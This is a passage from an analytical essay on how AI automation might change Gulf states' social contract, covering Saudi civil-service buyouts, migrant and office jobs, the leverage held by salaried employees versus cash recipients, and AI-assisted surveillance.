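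The budget limits how many people can leave. Experts quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Approves ‘Golden Handshake’ Program Inspired by Global Models* expected payments worth between 12 and 60 months' salary. If the average applicant earns 12,000 riyals a month, the budget would cover about 18,000 to 89,000 people, or 1.5 to 7.4 per cent of the state's 1.2 million non-military employees in late 2024.

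Under the scheme, government employees agree to leave in return for a large payment. They can't return to government service, and the government abolishes any non-supervisory post they leave (Ajel). As with the end of the job guarantee, the loss falls on younger Saudis, who have no post to defend and no colleagues to organise with. The scheme shows how a government could automate its offices without dismissing anyone. It isn't evidence that AI is replacing civil servants, because the government approved it before AI agents were common.

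### Fewer migrants or fewer clerks?

Alexander is optimistic about AI in the Gulf partly because it could reduce the need for low-skilled foreign workers. If half of all foreigners left as a result, citizens' share of the population would rise from 56 to 71 per cent in Saudi Arabia, but only from about 12 to 21 per cent in Qatar. Citizens would also pay a larger share of any VAT.

But low-skilled migrants would probably not be the first to lose their jobs. Most of them build, clean, drive or cook, and software alone can't do that. Georgetown University's article forecasts that AI will have little direct effect on such jobs by 2030 and the largest effect on junior and middle-ranking office jobs. Foreigners hold most of these office jobs too, but young Saudis and Emiratis are training for them. The forecasts are the author's own estimates, based largely on interviews. They predate the AI agents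 of 2026, so AI may affect more office jobs than he expected.

This is awkward for governments trying to move citizens into private firms. Saudi Arabia has raised its quota for citizens in marketing jobs to 60 per cent, according to Annahar's *Gulf economies are redesigning work itself*. AI can already write advertisements and analyse sales, so the quota may give Saudis a larger share of a shrinking occupation.

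So far, the employment data show neither effect. In 2025, the number of foreign workers was still growing faster than the number of working citizens. Unemployment among Saudis was 7.5 per cent when the Golden Handshake began and 7.2 per cent in Annahar's later figures, so there is no sign that large numbers of clerks had lost their jobs. But most of these figures predate the UAE's agents. The war will also make the 2026 figures hard to interpret, since a fall in the number of migrants could be due to cancelled building projects.

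### What could replace the salary?

Suppose AI takes over the work of 60 of a ministry's 100 clerks, who each earn 12,000 riyals a month. If the ministry keeps them all, it pays the same wages as before, plus the cost of the software. If it dismisses the 60 and pays them 6,000 riyals each, it saves 360,000 riyals a month. But citizens who never had a government job would want the payment too, and if 60 of them received it, the saving would disappear.

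Gulf governments would find it politically easier to offer citizens jobs with little work, because their ministries already employ more people than they need. Even the Saudi cost-of-living allowance of 2018, part of a package worth 50 billion riyals, went to state employees (World Economic Forum's *Saudi Arabia is paying some citizens* (2018)). Qataris in the 2016 choice experiment preferred government job opportunities to a social allowance.

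Hertog suggests avoiding the choice by sharing oil wealth in a form that makes private jobs pay enough to live on. Strategy&'s *Redefining the social contract*, a consultancy paper he co-wrote, proposes permanent income supplements for lower earners. These would help an Omani salesman compete with a foreigner who accepts 150 rials a month. They would help much less if the shop replaced both of them with software, because only people with jobs would receive the supplements.

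### Does a salary give more leverage than a transfer?

In principle it does, because an employee can stop working, work slowly or reveal what the government is doing, and someone who only receives money can't. There is some Gulf evidence for each of these:

- **Striking:** Bahraini teachers disrupted schools in 2011, but employers dismissed thousands of people after the wider strikes.
- **Stalling:** Hertog's 2010 book on the Saudi state, *Princes, Brokers, and Bureaucrats*, describes how officials in rival ministries held up economic reforms that the leadership had approved.
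- **Leaking:** In 2006 Salah al-Bandar, a British adviser to Bahrain's government, released documents that he said revealed a secret plan to manipulate that year's elections. The government deported him, and a court banned the press from covering the affair.

The Saudi king's reversal of the 2016 pay cuts is harder to classify. There was no known strike, and the cuts affected most working Saudis. Cutting a transfer that as many people lived on might have frightened him just as much. The main reason to think otherwise is that the pay cuts affected soldiers, whose obedience a ruler needs.

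If AI does a clerk's work and the ministry keeps him on out of kindness or caution, he can no longer disrupt anything by refusing to work. He may still see documents and have colleagues to organise with, but his manager can fire him for joining a protest. A cash payment guaranteed by law to every citizen might leave him freer, because the government could not so easily take it from him alone. This protection would be weak in the Gulf, where several governments can strip a critic of his nationality, and his benefits with it. A salary for unnecessary work could give citizens as little leverage as a cash payment, and more reason to keep quiet.

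Automation would also affect citizens who deal with these offices. If an automated agent issued permits by fixed rules, officials could not favor their relatives, so people without connections might wait less. But officials could also no longer delay an order they thought unjust, or quietly make an exception for someone.

### Surveillance with fewer people

Watching a population used to take many people. In 1989 the East German secret police had roughly 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers, together about one in every 60 people in the country. Informers lie, settle scores and sometimes change sides, and a government has to reward them. Spyware replaces some of them. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, one of the five Emirati activists arrested in April 2011. It suspected the UAE government.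 Officers still have to read what spyware collects, but far fewer are needed if AI can sort the messages and camera footage first.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu argued that a dictator who doesn't know who his opponents are has to be generous to everyone, whereas one who can identify them can punish them and spend less on the rest. He compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems, and found that the systems led counties to arrest more activists and provide fewer public goods. Chinese county officials don't have a Gulf ruler's oil money, so the reduction in public goods may be smaller in the Gulf. But if Gulf rulers are generous partly because they fear unknown opponents, better surveillance would give them less reason to be.

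Surveillance can't reveal everything, because people who know the state reads their messages put less in them, as Saudi critics learned to do in the 1990s. Governments still need people to make arrests.

Security work is a large source of public jobs. The 60,000 interior ministry jobs that King Abdullah promised in 2011 gave many Saudi families a reason to support him. A ruler who automated such work would need fewer people to obey him, but would also lose one of his main ways of securing citizens' loyalty.
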